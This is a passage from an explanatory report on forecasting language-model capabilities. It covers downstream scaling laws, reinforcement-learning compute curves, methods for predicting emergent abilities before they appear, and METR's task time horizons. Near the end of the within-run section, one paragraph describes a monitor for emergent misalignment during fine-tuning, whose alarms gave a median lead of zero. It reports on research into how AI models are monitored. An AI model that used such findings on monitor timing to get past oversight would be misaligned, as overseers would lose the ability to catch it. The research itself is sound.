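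Bhagia and colleagues could forecast multiple-choice scores on MMLU only by fitting the S-curve to each target model's own checkpoints after this rise. Their forecasts came within 0.4 points of the final score, but they had to wait until the larger model was a quarter of the way through training and the smaller one was halfway through, by which time the ability had already appeared.

Meta used a similar method to forecast the ARC Challenge score of its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it first fitted a straight line relating compute to loss on the correct answers, using models trained with 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP. It then fitted an S-curve relating that loss to accuracy, adding the older Llama 2 models. Because those had used more compute, the second step extrapolated less far than the first. Meta describes the forecast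 as quite accurate and says it only slightly underestimated the final score.

That is impressive for the task on which the OLMo ladder did worst, but the conditions were easier. GPT-4 had already scored 96.3% on ARC Challenge, so a model of Llama 3's size would probably score near the top of the S-curve, where the curve is almost flat and even a sizeable error in predicted loss would barely change the score. Meta plotted the forecast for only this benchmark, so readers can't judge from the report how well the method worked on others.

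### GPT-4's coding forecast

Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI registered a forecast of its performance on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. The models in the fit used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that pass the problem's tests, and OpenAI assumed that

average of −ln(pass rate) = A·C^(−α)

over a group of problems. This is a single-exponent law with no floor, so it implies that every pass rate eventually approaches 100%.

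The law requires a pass rate above zero for every problem and every model, so OpenAI fitted it only to problems that each small model solved at least once in many attempts. It excluded the 15 hardest problems, about 9% of the set, and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It published the plot for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. OpenAI says that four of the other five forecasts were almost as good and that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

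The exclusion removes the problems that would tell a forecaster most about new abilities. Those 15 are the ones that small models essentially never solved, and the result gives no information about when a larger model would begin to solve them. (Forecasts for abilities at that stage require other methods.)

The average of the logarithms also differs from the score that most people quote. If a model passes one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, its average pass rate is 50%, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 30%. To forecast the overall HumanEval score, a developer would also need to predict how much pass rates vary across problems.

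OpenAI gave Hindsight Neglect as an example of a task where extrapolation would have failed. In this task, a model must judge whether a bet was sensible given what was known at the time, regardless of how it turned out. Among OpenAI's earlier models, larger ones did worse. GPT-4 reversed the trend, so a curve fitted to the earlier models would have predicted the wrong direction of change.

### Error and distance

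The table lists the forecasts described so far and how far each one extrapolated in compute. For Gadre and colleagues and for Llama 3, the loss step and the score step used different sets of models. The table gives the distance for the score step for Gadre and colleagues, and for the loss step for Llama 3.

| Forecast | Distance | What it predicted | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owen | 10 | BIG-Bench Hard average | 6 points |
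| Owen | 10 | Single BIG-Bench tasks | 18 points |
| Gadre and colleagues | 24 | Average of 17 tasks | 0.05% to 2.9% of the error rate |
| Bhagia and colleagues, 7 billion parameters | 80 | Eight single tasks | 0.6 to 10.4 points, average 3.8 |
| Bhagia and colleagues, 13 billion parameters | 200 | Eight single tasks | 0.3 to 11.1 points, average 4.2 |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | At least 1,000 | Groups of coding problems | No figure |
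| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 3,800 | ARC Challenge | "Slightly" too low, no figure |

Error doesn't grow steadily down the table, because the studies differ in their tasks and in how carefully they controlled the training recipe. Owen's single-task forecasts extrapolated the shortest distance and had the largest errors. The two longest forecasts come from companies that chose which results to publish and gave no error figure.

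Distance greatly affects accuracy within a single study. When Bhagia and colleagues cut the ladder's compute from 3.2% to 0.1% of the 7-billion-parameter model's, the error on MMLU rose from 1.3% to about 12%. When they applied the full ladder to a 32-billion-parameter model, at a distance of nearly 600, errors were larger overall, but the forecasts for HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa stayed within 3 points. They also found that, for a fixed budget, adding larger models to the ladder helped more than training the small ones for longer.

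*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tested how far ahead in training compute forecasts remain useful. It fitted a power law with a floor to −ln(pass@k), where pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The target was the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, trained with 2.16 × 10^22 FLOP. The study refitted the law repeatedly, each time lowering the maximum compute of the other models included. Forecasts were useful as long as the fit included models within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute. With only smaller models, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable. The factor of 100 is at most a rough guide because it comes from one model family on one benchmark.

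### How many tasks scale predictably

All of these studies selected their tasks in some way. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, instead went through all 46 tasks on which Gadre and colleagues had tested their models. They asked whether each score followed a straight line once they had transformed the loss, for example by taking its exponential. Eighteen tasks did, or 39%. They sorted the other 28 into five irregular patterns:

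| Pattern | Task score as pretraining loss falls |
|---|---|
| Inverse | Gets worse |
| Nonmonotonic | Changes direction at least once |
| Noisy | Follows a trend, but with wide scatter |
| Trendless | Shows no visible relation to loss |
| Breakthrough | Stays low, then climbs steeply in an S-shape |

Averaging over more questions or more runs could reduce noise, but it won't help if the curve changes direction at scales larger than those of the fitted models. A breakthrough task poses the same problem for a forecaster as a sharp break in a scaling curve.

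The 39% figure depends partly on which tasks the collection contains. Two of the 46 tasks have only 32 questions each. At 50% accuracy, the standard error on a test of that size is about 9 points, which could hide a real trend or create a false one. HellaSwag, by comparison, has 10,042 questions and a standard error of about half a point. Many of the tasks were also too hard for the models, and a score that stays near chance shows no clear trend, even if it might improve regularly later. Some of these tasks would probably move into another category with larger models.

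Near-chance scores can't explain all the irregular results. CommonsenseQA met Gadre and colleagues' cutoff of 10 points above chance, yet Lourie and colleagues classified it as nonmonotonic in the same data. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because Gadre and colleagues claimed only that averages were predictable. They reported large errors on single tasks and left single-task forecasts to future work.

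Whether a task counts as predictable also depends on how researchers set up the experiment. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks across two sets of models, the first from Gadre and colleagues and the second from Magnusson and colleagues. The two groups used some of the same training text but different architectures, prompts and answer formats. CommonsenseQA scores followed a clean trend in the second set, while the first set had been tested on a version with fewer answer choices. Scores on BoolQ, a test made up of yes-or-no questions, improved visibly in the first set but showed no trend in the second, because those models covered too narrow a range of loss. Lourie and colleagues left Social IQa out of their analysis because the version that Gadre and colleagues probably used had wrong answers marked as correct.

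The text used to measure loss can even reverse a comparison between training sets. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, and plotted their scores against loss on two kinds of text:

- On HellaSwag, the two groups lay on the same curve when the researchers measured loss on C4's web text. When they measured it on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models appeared much better at the same loss.
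- On CoQA, which asks questions about a passage in conversation, the RedPajama models appeared better with loss on C4 and the C4 models appeared better with loss on code.

Each pair of plots used the same models and task scores. C4 contains very little code, so models trained on it have a high loss on code relative to their general ability. Measuring loss on code shifts their curve towards higher loss, so they seem to reach any given score sooner as loss falls. A developer who used such plots to choose training data could pick either dataset, depending on the validation text.

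Lourie and colleagues caution that their data come from only two projects, which may share biases, and that better methods could make task scores easier to predict. In the later *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues suggest that task scores are hard to predict partly because of poor tuning. Laws for task scores are built on loss laws, they suggest, so tuning errors in the loss laws carry over and compound over several stages of training.

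### Predicting scores directly from compute

Each extra step adds error, so Bhagia and colleagues tried to predict scores directly from compute by merging their two curves into one formula with seven constants. The average error exceeded 30 points. They could fit the formula only to the 16 finished ladder models, not the 1,400 checkpoints, and on CommonsenseQA its forecast did not depend on model size.

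*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports much better results with a simpler direct law and concludes that benchmark accuracy "scales predictably with training compute". The merged formula may therefore have failed more because it has many constants than because it predicts accuracy directly.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (February 2026) accepts that direct forecasts can be reliable when one team controls the training recipe, but it describes task-score laws for models in general as "substantially noisier and less reliable" than loss laws. It estimates the best score attainable with a given amount of compute instead of the typical score. That estimate suits a regulator, who usually cares more about what a well-trained model could do than about the average one, but a developer can't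 use it to predict the score of a particular run.

Others keep an intermediate measure but look for a better one than loss. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) extrapolated accuracy along the training run of a single 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model. On ARC Challenge, its proxy metric gave a typical error of 2 points, compared with 7 for an S-curve in loss and 13 for an exponential curve like that of Gadre and colleagues. The order reversed on ARC-Easy, where the exponential curve missed by 0.1 points, the S-curve by 3.6 and the proxy by 4.9. The best method differed between two halves of the same science test, so a forecaster would have trouble choosing one in advance.

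*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* uses no fixed formula. Its networks predict later task scores from earlier ones and from the losses on individual tokens.

As of 2026, a developer who keeps the recipe fixed and extrapolates over a factor of 10 to 100 can reasonably expect to predict an average score to within a few percent. For a single task with thousands of questions that small models already do well above chance, an error of one to three points is realistic. On smaller or noisier tests, the error can easily be ten points. These figures come mostly from target models trained with at most about 10^24 FLOP, far less than the largest current models, and from benchmarks that are now easy, such as HellaSwag, on which GPT-4 scored 95.3% in 2023. Much less evidence has been published about long, open-ended tasks, which now attract most of the interest.

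### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

A forecast for a pretrained model may not hold for the product that users get. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* notes that later training can shift task scores substantially without changing pretraining compute. It also cites evidence from Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues that training on the kind of task tested can make scores look more predictable while mixing up the effects of scale and a model's date.

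The size of the shift depends on the training method. OpenAI found that training GPT-4 with human feedback left its average score on multiple-choice exams about the same. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers can change scores far more. The model attempts many problems, a program checks each answer, and the training algorithm makes successful attempts more likely. Developers now use large amounts of compute for this kind of training.

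Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted a curve to this stage. Their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. They measured the pass rate R on maths problems held out from training and modelled it as

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning and R₀ is the starting pass rate. A is the ceiling that the run approaches, C_mid is the compute at which it has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the rise is.

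This curve is closely related to the scaling laws for loss. The remaining gap to the ceiling is

A − R = (A − R₀)/(1 + (C/C_mid)^B)

which is a broken power law that starts flat and has one break, at C_mid. Far above the break, the gap shrinks as C^(−B), so it follows a single-exponent law with A in place of the floor.

The longest test fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of an 8-billion-parameter model's run and extrapolated to 100,000. Another test, on a larger mixture-of-experts model, fitted up to 16,000 GPU-hours and extrapolated to 45,000. The later results closely followed the curve in both cases. These extrapolations span factors of 2 and about 2.8, compared with 300 for Marin's preregistered loss forecast. Each also stayed within a single run, so these tests don't show whether reinforcement learning on a small model can predict the result for a large one.

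Extrapolating to twice the compute can be an easy test. Suppose B is 1 and the fit ends when the run has made 80% of its possible gain. Doubling the compute raises that to 89%. If the total possible gain is 30 points, a forecast of no further improvement would be off by only 2.7 points.

Forecasting from an earlier stage would be more useful but is much harder. Well below C_mid, the formula reduces to

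R − R₀ ≈ (A − R₀)·(C/C_mid)^B

Only the combination (A − R₀)/C_mid^B affects the early results. With B equal to 1, a run that can gain 20 points would look almost the same at first as one that can gain 40 points and has twice the C_mid, although their final scores would differ by 20 points. The fit can separate them only once the curve begins to bend.

Khatri and colleagues found that some design choices changed the ceiling, A, while others, such as how to normalise the rewards, mainly changed how quickly a run approached it. The ceiling therefore matters when a developer chooses between recipes, because a recipe that is ahead after a short run can finish behind after a longer one. Their forecasts are also for new problems of the same kind as those used in training. To predict performance on a different task, such as fixing a large codebase, a developer would need another curve relating the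 two scores, which would have its own error.

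## Methods for forecasting an ability before it appears

The forecasts of task scores described so far relied on models that could already do part of the task. When every available model scores at chance, the score curve is flat and gives almost no sign of a sharp break further along. Forecasters then need another measurement that is already changing. Researchers have tried using very rare successes, the effect of training on the task, scores on other benchmarks, separate trends for easy and hard questions, and changes inside a model during training.

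### Counting rare successes

A model that fails a question once may still answer it correctly in one of 10,000 attempts. In *Unlock Predictable Scaling from Emergent Abilities*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested a 410-million-parameter Pythia model on 41 questions that ask for a film's title from a row of emojis. With one attempt at each question, as in an ordinary test, it got none right. The number it answered correctly at least once rose to 2 with 100 attempts at each question and to 31 with 10,000.

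Their method, PassUntil, measures that chance and extrapolates it:

1. Sample answers to a question until r of them pass, and record the number of attempts, K. Hu and colleagues set r to 1 or 2 and stop after about 100,000 attempts.
2. Estimate the pass rate as r divided by the average K.
3. Fit pass rate = exp(−c·N^(−α)) to a series of models with N parameters. This is the exact-match curve from earlier, with no floor.
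4. Use the curve to predict the pass rate of a larger model.

If the true pass rate is P, the number of attempts K needed to get r passes has an expected value of r/P. With r = 1, that is 100 attempts for a pass rate of 1% and 100,000 for a pass rate of 0.001%. The estimate is also noisy, because for small P the standard deviation of K is about 1/√r of its mean, so with r = 1 the two are about equal. Hu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased, but their proof uses the expected value of K. Dividing 1 by K from a single trial overestimates a pass rate of 0.1% about sevenfold on average, so the forecaster needs repeated trials or many questions.

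This extra resolution gives less warning of abilities that improve more sharply with scale. Suppose an ordinary test can detect a pass rate of 1% and heavy sampling can detect 0.001%. The negative logarithm of the pass rate is 2.5 times as large at 0.001% as at 1%, so heavy sampling can detect the ability in models that are smaller by a factor of 2.5^(1/α). This factor is 450 when the exponent α is 0.15, but only 2.8 when α is 0.9, which is roughly the value implied by GPT-3's three-digit addition scores.

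Hu and colleagues fitted the curve to models of 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and predicted the scores of a 2.4-billion-parameter model, which used about 2.6 times as much compute as the largest model in the fit. They made one forecast by fitting the average score and another by fitting each question separately. For questions with too few successes to fit, they extrapolated the loss on the correct answer and converted it to a pass rate, using the relation between loss and pass rate on easier questions.

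| Task | Measured | Forecast from average score | Forecast from separate questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, models trained on code | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, models trained on code and text | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The paper's headline error of 0.05% is for the first row, the best of the four. The last two rows are closer to the hard case, since even the target model would probably have scored zero on a normal test. On those rows, the separate-question forecasts missed by 2% and 19% of the true pass rate. These are good results for such rare events, but the target model still failed almost every time, so they don't show that the method can predict when a model will reach a useful pass rate such as 80%.

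The method needs tasks where random guessing scores zero. On a four-option question, guessing is right a quarter of the time, which hides any small improvement. The method also needs a reliable automatic check, because 100,000 answers are too many to grade by hand.

A more serious problem is that some abilities improve faster than the fitted law predicts. Hu and colleagues found this on four BIG-Bench tasks that ask a model to follow unusual patterns from examples in the prompt. Under the law, a plot of log(−log P) against log N is a straight line, but on these tasks it bent downwards, meaning the pass rate increasingly outpaced the law. They propose defining an emergent ability by this bend. They fitted curves to these tasks afterwards but did not predict the results in advance.

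Long chains of reasoning can't explain the bend if each step follows the law. The negative logarithms of the steps' pass rates add up, and as models grow, the slowest-improving step makes up a growing share of the total, so progress slows relative to the law. Hu and colleagues suggest instead that a model contains several circuits (groups of components that carry out a computation) that can each solve the task, and that the best one determines the result.

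For example, suppose one circuit has a pass rate of exp(−7·N^(−0.1)) and another exp(−12·N^(−0.5)), where N is model size relative to the largest model tested. At N = 1, the first succeeds 0.09% of the time and the second 0.0006%, so nearly every observed success comes from the first. For a model 100 times larger, extrapolating the first circuit gives a pass rate of 1.2%, but the second succeeds 30% of the time. Hu and colleagues tested their explanation only by showing that a two-circuit curve fits well. If they are right, even perfect measurements of rare successes could produce a forecast based on the wrong circuit.

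Later work tries to reduce the number of samples needed. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) uses 1 to 100 samples per problem to predict success within 10 to 1,000 attempts, and checks the predictions against 10,000 samples per problem. The method predicts the effect of giving the same model more attempts, not of using a larger model, but this matters to a developer worried about a harmful behaviour that occurs rarely across many uses.

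*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that such savings are limited, because n samples per problem determine only n facts (the first n moments) about how pass rates vary between problems, however many problems the test contains. Suppose a model gets one attempt at each problem and passes 1% of them. If every problem has a pass rate of 1%, 100 attempts would solve 63% of them. If the model always solves 1% of the problems and never solves the rest, 100 attempts would still solve 1%. Any forecast between those two figures requires an assumption about how pass rates vary.

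### Training on the task and extrapolating back

Fine-tuning can bring out an ability in a model that doesn't show it when prompted. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that the more task examples they used, the weaker the model in which the ability first appeared. They measured this shift and extrapolated it back to a model that sees only a few examples in its prompt:

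1. Take checkpoints from one pretraining run, all of them at chance on the task.
2. Fine-tune each checkpoint on task datasets of different sizes, and measure its score.
3. Fit the score as A·max(E − L, 0) + B, where L is the pretraining loss. The score stays at B until the loss falls to E, the onset, and then rises in a straight line.
4. At the same time, fit the way the onset moves with the number of fine-tuning examples D, using E(D) = k·(log D)^a + C.
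5. Set D to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt, and read off the onset without fine-tuning.

The fit gives most weight to the smallest datasets that still produce an onset, often a few hundred examples, because they are closest to the case being predicted. Setting the dataset size D to one example, or to twice the number of examples in the prompt, made little difference to the prediction.

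Snell and colleagues used checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model for the fit, and models with 7 and 13 billion parameters to locate the true onset. They tested MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA (a test of whether sentences are grammatical). With all the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints in the fit, the forecast onset fell within 0.1 nats of the true one on every task. They then removed the later checkpoints to see how early a forecast could succeed:

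| Task | Compute at the first post-onset checkpoint, relative to the largest needed in the fit |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

The GSM8K figure is less reliable than the others. It is based on the earliest successful forecast, although a later one, with more data, narrowly failed. Three of the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints were also slightly past the onset, which the researchers could tell only by looking at larger models. Those checkpoints scored below 3%, compared with 2.6% for always giving the most common training answer.

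The criterion for success, an error of at most 0.1 nats, also allows large errors in compute. In the worked example, if the true onset were at a loss of 2.05 (about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP), forecasts of 2.15 (about 2 × 10^23 FLOP) and 1.95 (about 10^25 FLOP) would both count as successes. Many of the actual errors were much smaller than 0.1 nats, but a forecast that only just passed could be wrong by more than the fourfold lead.

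Snell and colleagues also tried a harder coding benchmark, APPS, on which the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of problems. They predicted the ability would probably appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check this forecast without a larger model trained on the same data, but the experiment does show that fine-tuning moves the onset on a more complex task.

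Forecasting from fine-tuned models works on multiple-choice questions, unlike repeated sampling, but it needs training examples of the ability. These may be hard to obtain for long tasks that combine many skills, and Snell and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning may be less effective on such tasks. They also don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up learning of a new ability or reveals one the model already has. For a capability threshold concerned with misuse, the point at which the ability appears after fine-tuning may matter more than the point forecast for models without it, because anyone with access to a model's parameters could fine-tune it.

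### Using scores on other benchmarks

A model at chance on one task usually scores above chance on others. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used those scores to compare models from different developers without training new ones. The paper collected results on eight standard benchmarks for 77 pretrained models from 21 families, then added other models for further tests, bringing the total to about 100 public models.

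Three numbers per model accounted for about 97% of the variation in the eight scores. The first, roughly a weighted average of all the benchmarks, accounted for nearly 80% on its own. The second emphasised reasoning and the third programming. Within each family, the first number rose in an almost straight line with the logarithm of compute, but at a different rate for each family. In symbols, with S_m for the three numbers of model m in family f:

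S_m ≈ θ_f·log C_m + ν_f

σ^(−1)(score on the new task) ≈ β·S_m + α

where σ is an S-curve from zero to one, θ_f and ν_f are constants for the family, and β and α are constants for the task. All families share the second equation, so the forecaster can fit it to dozens of models instead of the three to five in a typical family. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) identifies this sharing as the main difference from ordinary scaling laws, which need separate coefficients for each family.

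Ruan and colleagues tested the method on four BIG-Bench tasks from Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities. They fitted the curve to weaker models and used it to predict how stronger ones would perform. The table shows the typical prediction errors in percentage points, converted from the mean squared errors they reported.

| Task | Predicting from training compute | Predicting from other benchmarks |
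|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 6 |
| Questions in Persian | 14 | 6 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 | 11 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 | 10 |

They also published their fitted curves in May 2024 and tested them four months later on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. They report that these forecasts held up well on the four tasks. On grade-school maths problems with plain prompting, the forecasts were somewhat off, though better than those based on compute.

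Wu and Lo object that studies of this kind usually fit the S-curve to some models that are already past the onset, so they don't predict the onset. Ruan and colleagues partly concede this when they describe their own fitted models as "only slightly above random". They reduced their usual compute cutoff to a quarter on the arithmetic tasks because it included too many models with nearly perfect scores. On harder benchmarks they raised the cutoff to include more models with non-trivial scores, and they left out benchmarks on which no open model scored non-trivially.

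The objection holds when every fitted score is at chance, because an S-curve that rises soon then fits as well as one that rises much later. Adding more models at chance won't separate the two. Scores from a few models slightly above chance can locate the start of the rise, and the shared scale then helps to predict the rest. The method therefore works best for an ability that has just appeared in some model.

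It could also mislead if some developers had trained on a benchmark's questions. The method assumes that this hasn't happened.

### Separating easy and hard questions

Wu and Lo's own method does exclude models past the onset. By separating easy questions from hard ones, it exposes the opposing trends that can keep an overall score flat:

1. Choose the compute level T at which accuracy starts to rise, and keep only models below it.
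2. Score each question by −(1 − p)², where p is the right option's share of the probability given to all the options.
3. Sort the questions by their average score across these models, and divide them into easy, medium and hard groups.
4. Fit a fifth-degree polynomial in log compute to the easy group and a second-degree polynomial to the hard group.
5. Extend both curves past T, average them, and convert the result to accuracy with a straight line fitted to the same small models.

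Wu and Lo tested their new method on 56 public models. Fitted to the small models, it predicted the later rise in MMLU performance, which an S-curve fitted to the same models missed. On arithmetic, the S-curve's forecast was reasonable but missed the acceleration. On a test of analogies, accuracy fell slightly as models approached the onset of the ability. The S-curve predicted a flat line, while the new method correctly predicted a rise but overestimated its size. Wu and Lo plot these results but give no error figures.

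The main weakness is in the first step, where Wu and Lo picked T by eye from a plot that included the larger models, so they had to know where the onset was before deciding which models to use. Lowering the MMLU cutoff from 3.2 × 10^22 to 2 × 10^22 FLOP, a factor of only 1.6, made the fifth-degree polynomial's forecast fail, although a third-degree polynomial still worked. On Persian questions, the third-degree curve was too flat. Polynomials of higher degree than those chosen generally did badly.

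The forecast also partly depends on already knowing the result, because Wu and Lo had seen a rise in both groups beyond T in the full data and considered only polynomial shapes that suited it. A second-degree curve that has fallen and begun to level off has to turn upwards eventually, whether or not the ability is about to appear. The opposing trends were absent on three tasks that improve steadily with scale, but Wu and Lo didn't test a task on which accuracy stays flat throughout, so their results don't show how often the method predicts a rise that never comes.

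*Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025) also groups questions, but uses the groups to find a subset whose scores scale predictably. Many of the hardest questions in MATH, a collection of competition problems, fell outside that subset because a 12-billion-parameter model scored near zero on them. The forecasts therefore needed an adjustment for these questions, which matter most for a new ability.

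### Warning signs during a training run

The methods above compare models of different strength, but a developer can also watch for an ability during a single training run. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) does this for induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence by finding its earlier occurrence and copying what came next. Induction needs two attention heads. The one that attends to the previous token forms first, so Howe used it as the warning signal. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Howe ran the experiments on small models with one consumer graphics card.

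Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, changing only the seed. The warning sign for induction was a first-layer head attending strongly enough to the previous token. Howe counted induction as learned when repetition lowered the model's loss by at least 2 nats in two consecutive tests.

The models learned induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarms went off in nearly the same order in which the models learned it, with a rank correlation of 0.977, and the median lead was 975 steps, or about 15% of the time to onset. The best possible alarm based on training loss had the same rank correlation but a median lead of only 50 steps. It ranked the runs well because it went off as the ability was appearing.

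Howe used 15 of the runs to set a prediction interval about 300 steps wide, and it contained the onset in all 15 of the others. Always guessing 6,525 steps, the midpoint of the observed range, would be off by at most 875 steps, so the signal adds useful precision, but the onset varied little across seeds to begin with. The same rule then predicted an interval containing the onset in all 10 runs with a wider model and less repetition, and in 9 of 10 runs with a different artificial language. Howe had fixed the rule and committed it to a public repository before these runs, though no third party registered it.

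A warning system should also avoid false alarms. In 15 runs, Howe made induction either impossible, by using a single layer, or useless, by removing all repetition from the text, and the alarm never went off. Howe then designed a language to cause false alarms, in which knowing the previous token also helped with ordinary prediction. The alarm went off in all 10 runs where the models couldn't learn induction.

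Requiring a second signal fixed this. The combined alarm goes off only if the attention head has formed and the model has also begun to do slightly better on repeated text. It gave no false alarms in the 10 blocked runs. In 10 unblocked runs, it ranked the onsets perfectly and went off a median of 1,900 steps before onset. A correctly chosen alarm never went off in any of the 33 blocked runs, but at 95% confidence the false-alarm rate could still be up to about 9%.

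The alarm's lead time depends on how fast the model learns. Halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the lead in steps, so the onset would have fallen outside the fixed interval. Howe noticed afterwards that, across 80 runs, the alarm came about 84% of the way to onset. A new rule predicts the onset at 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step, and it then held for all five runs at a new learning rate. If the 84% figure held for a large model that gained an ability on day 60 of training, the developer would get just over nine days' warning.

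Public models provide some support, since the previous-token head appeared before induction in the Pythia models and two generations of OLMo. However, five series of Pythia checkpoints that share a batch size and context length all learned induction at about the same number of tokens, so they provide little evidence about differences between seeds. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that models trained with smaller batches take more steps to learn induction. A formula based on settings such as batch size and context length can forecast the onset before training starts, but the forecast is the same for every seed.

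*The Kinetics of Training* (2026) reports another preregistered test of timing within a run. It fitted one constant to five Pythia models and predicted the onset in six others. All six forecasts were within 25%, with a median error of 5%. A second version used only a single attention score, taken 0.36% of the way through training, before any model had the ability, and had a median error of 12.8%. Five of the six test models were Pythia versions trained on data with duplicates removed, so most of the test models were fairly similar to those used for the fit.

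An accurate detector may still give no advance warning. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) monitored models for emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly more generally. The monitor had a false-positive rate of 2%. But of the 24 alarms that could be timed, 16 came at the same step that misalignment reached the dangerous level, 4 came before it and 4 came after, for a median lead of zero.

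To use an internal signal, a developer has to know which circuit comes before the ability. Researchers know this for induction, but not for most abilities that would matter for a capability threshold. Howe also set the timing rule using runs that had already learned induction, and a developer would have no such runs for a wholly new ability.

### Comparing the methods

The table gives leads as ratios of compute where possible. The Howe ratio is between training steps in one run, so it is not directly comparable with ratios between models.

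| Method | Lead shown | False alarms | Needs data past the onset? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling (Hu and colleagues) | 2.6 times, to pass rates of 0.3% to 6% | Not measured | No, but needs occasional successes |
| Fine-tuning (Snell and colleagues) | 1.9 to 4.3 times | Not measured | Only after fine-tuning |
| Other benchmarks (Ruan and colleagues) | None shown from chance alone | Not measured | Usually a few models |
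| Easy and hard questions (Wu and Lo) | At most about 1.6 times on MMLU | Not measured | Not in the fit, but used to choose the cutoff |
| Signals within a run (Howe) | About 1.2 times | 10 of 10 for the simple alarm in the trap language, none for the combined one | Yes, to set the timing |

Fine-tuning has the best demonstrated lead, a factor of four in compute, for forecasting abilities that smaller models do not yet show. If compute grows fivefold a year, that lead is about ten months, which is enough time to prepare for a new ability. OpenAI reported a much longer extrapolation, 1,000-fold, for coding problems that smaller models could sometimes solve.

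The missing false-alarm rates matter as much as the short lead times. The first four methods were tested mostly on tasks that larger models were already known to solve, so a method that always predicted the ability would appear soon could have looked fairly good. A fair test would include tasks on which performance stayed at chance over the whole range forecast. Howe's trap language shows why such tasks are needed, because the simple alarm made no errors on blocked runs until those runs included something that looked like progress.

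A forecaster could combine methods that fail for different reasons. If repeated sampling shows a rising pass rate and fine-tuning predicts an onset at about the same scale, the forecast is more credible than one based on either result alone. None of the papers tests such a combination. The forecast should give a range, because the onset varies between seeds.

The newest large model tested in the five papers is Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024. The 2026 studies of timing used small models and covered only pretraining or fine-tuning. Ruan and colleagues left extensive inference-time computation to future work. None of the five methods has been shown to predict an ability that first appears through large-scale reinforcement learning.

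## Single-trend forecasts of frontier capability over time

Many public forecasts of AI leave out training compute altogether. The forecaster plots the best models' results against their release dates, fits one growth rate and extends the line:

h(t) = h₀ · 2^(t/T)

Here h is the measure of capability, h₀ its value today, t the time from now and T the doubling time. On a logarithmic vertical axis this is a straight line whose slope depends on T.

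If a measure grows as a power of compute, and compute grows by the same factor every year, the measure grows exponentially over time. But a trend over time reflects everything that changed between releases, including compute, data, algorithms and the later stages of training. A developer fitting a scaling law can hold the training recipe fixed, add runs and repeat them with new seeds, while a forecaster fitting a trend over time has only one history and gets a new data point only when a company builds a stronger model.

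### How METR estimates a time horizon

The best-known trend of this kind comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR tracks a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures the difficulty of tasks a model can do, not how long it can work alone. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

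The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, or relies on an expert's estimate where it has no such times. Each model then tries each task several times, and METR fits

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, h·(1/4)^(1/β).

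For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, the 50% horizon was about 12 hours and the 80% horizon about 70 minutes. Those figures imply a very gentle slope, with a β of about 0.6. At that slope, the model's predicted chance of success on a 30-hour task is still 37%.

A model's horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, but that rate is an average over tasks that differ a good deal. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

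### How the fitted period changes the forecast

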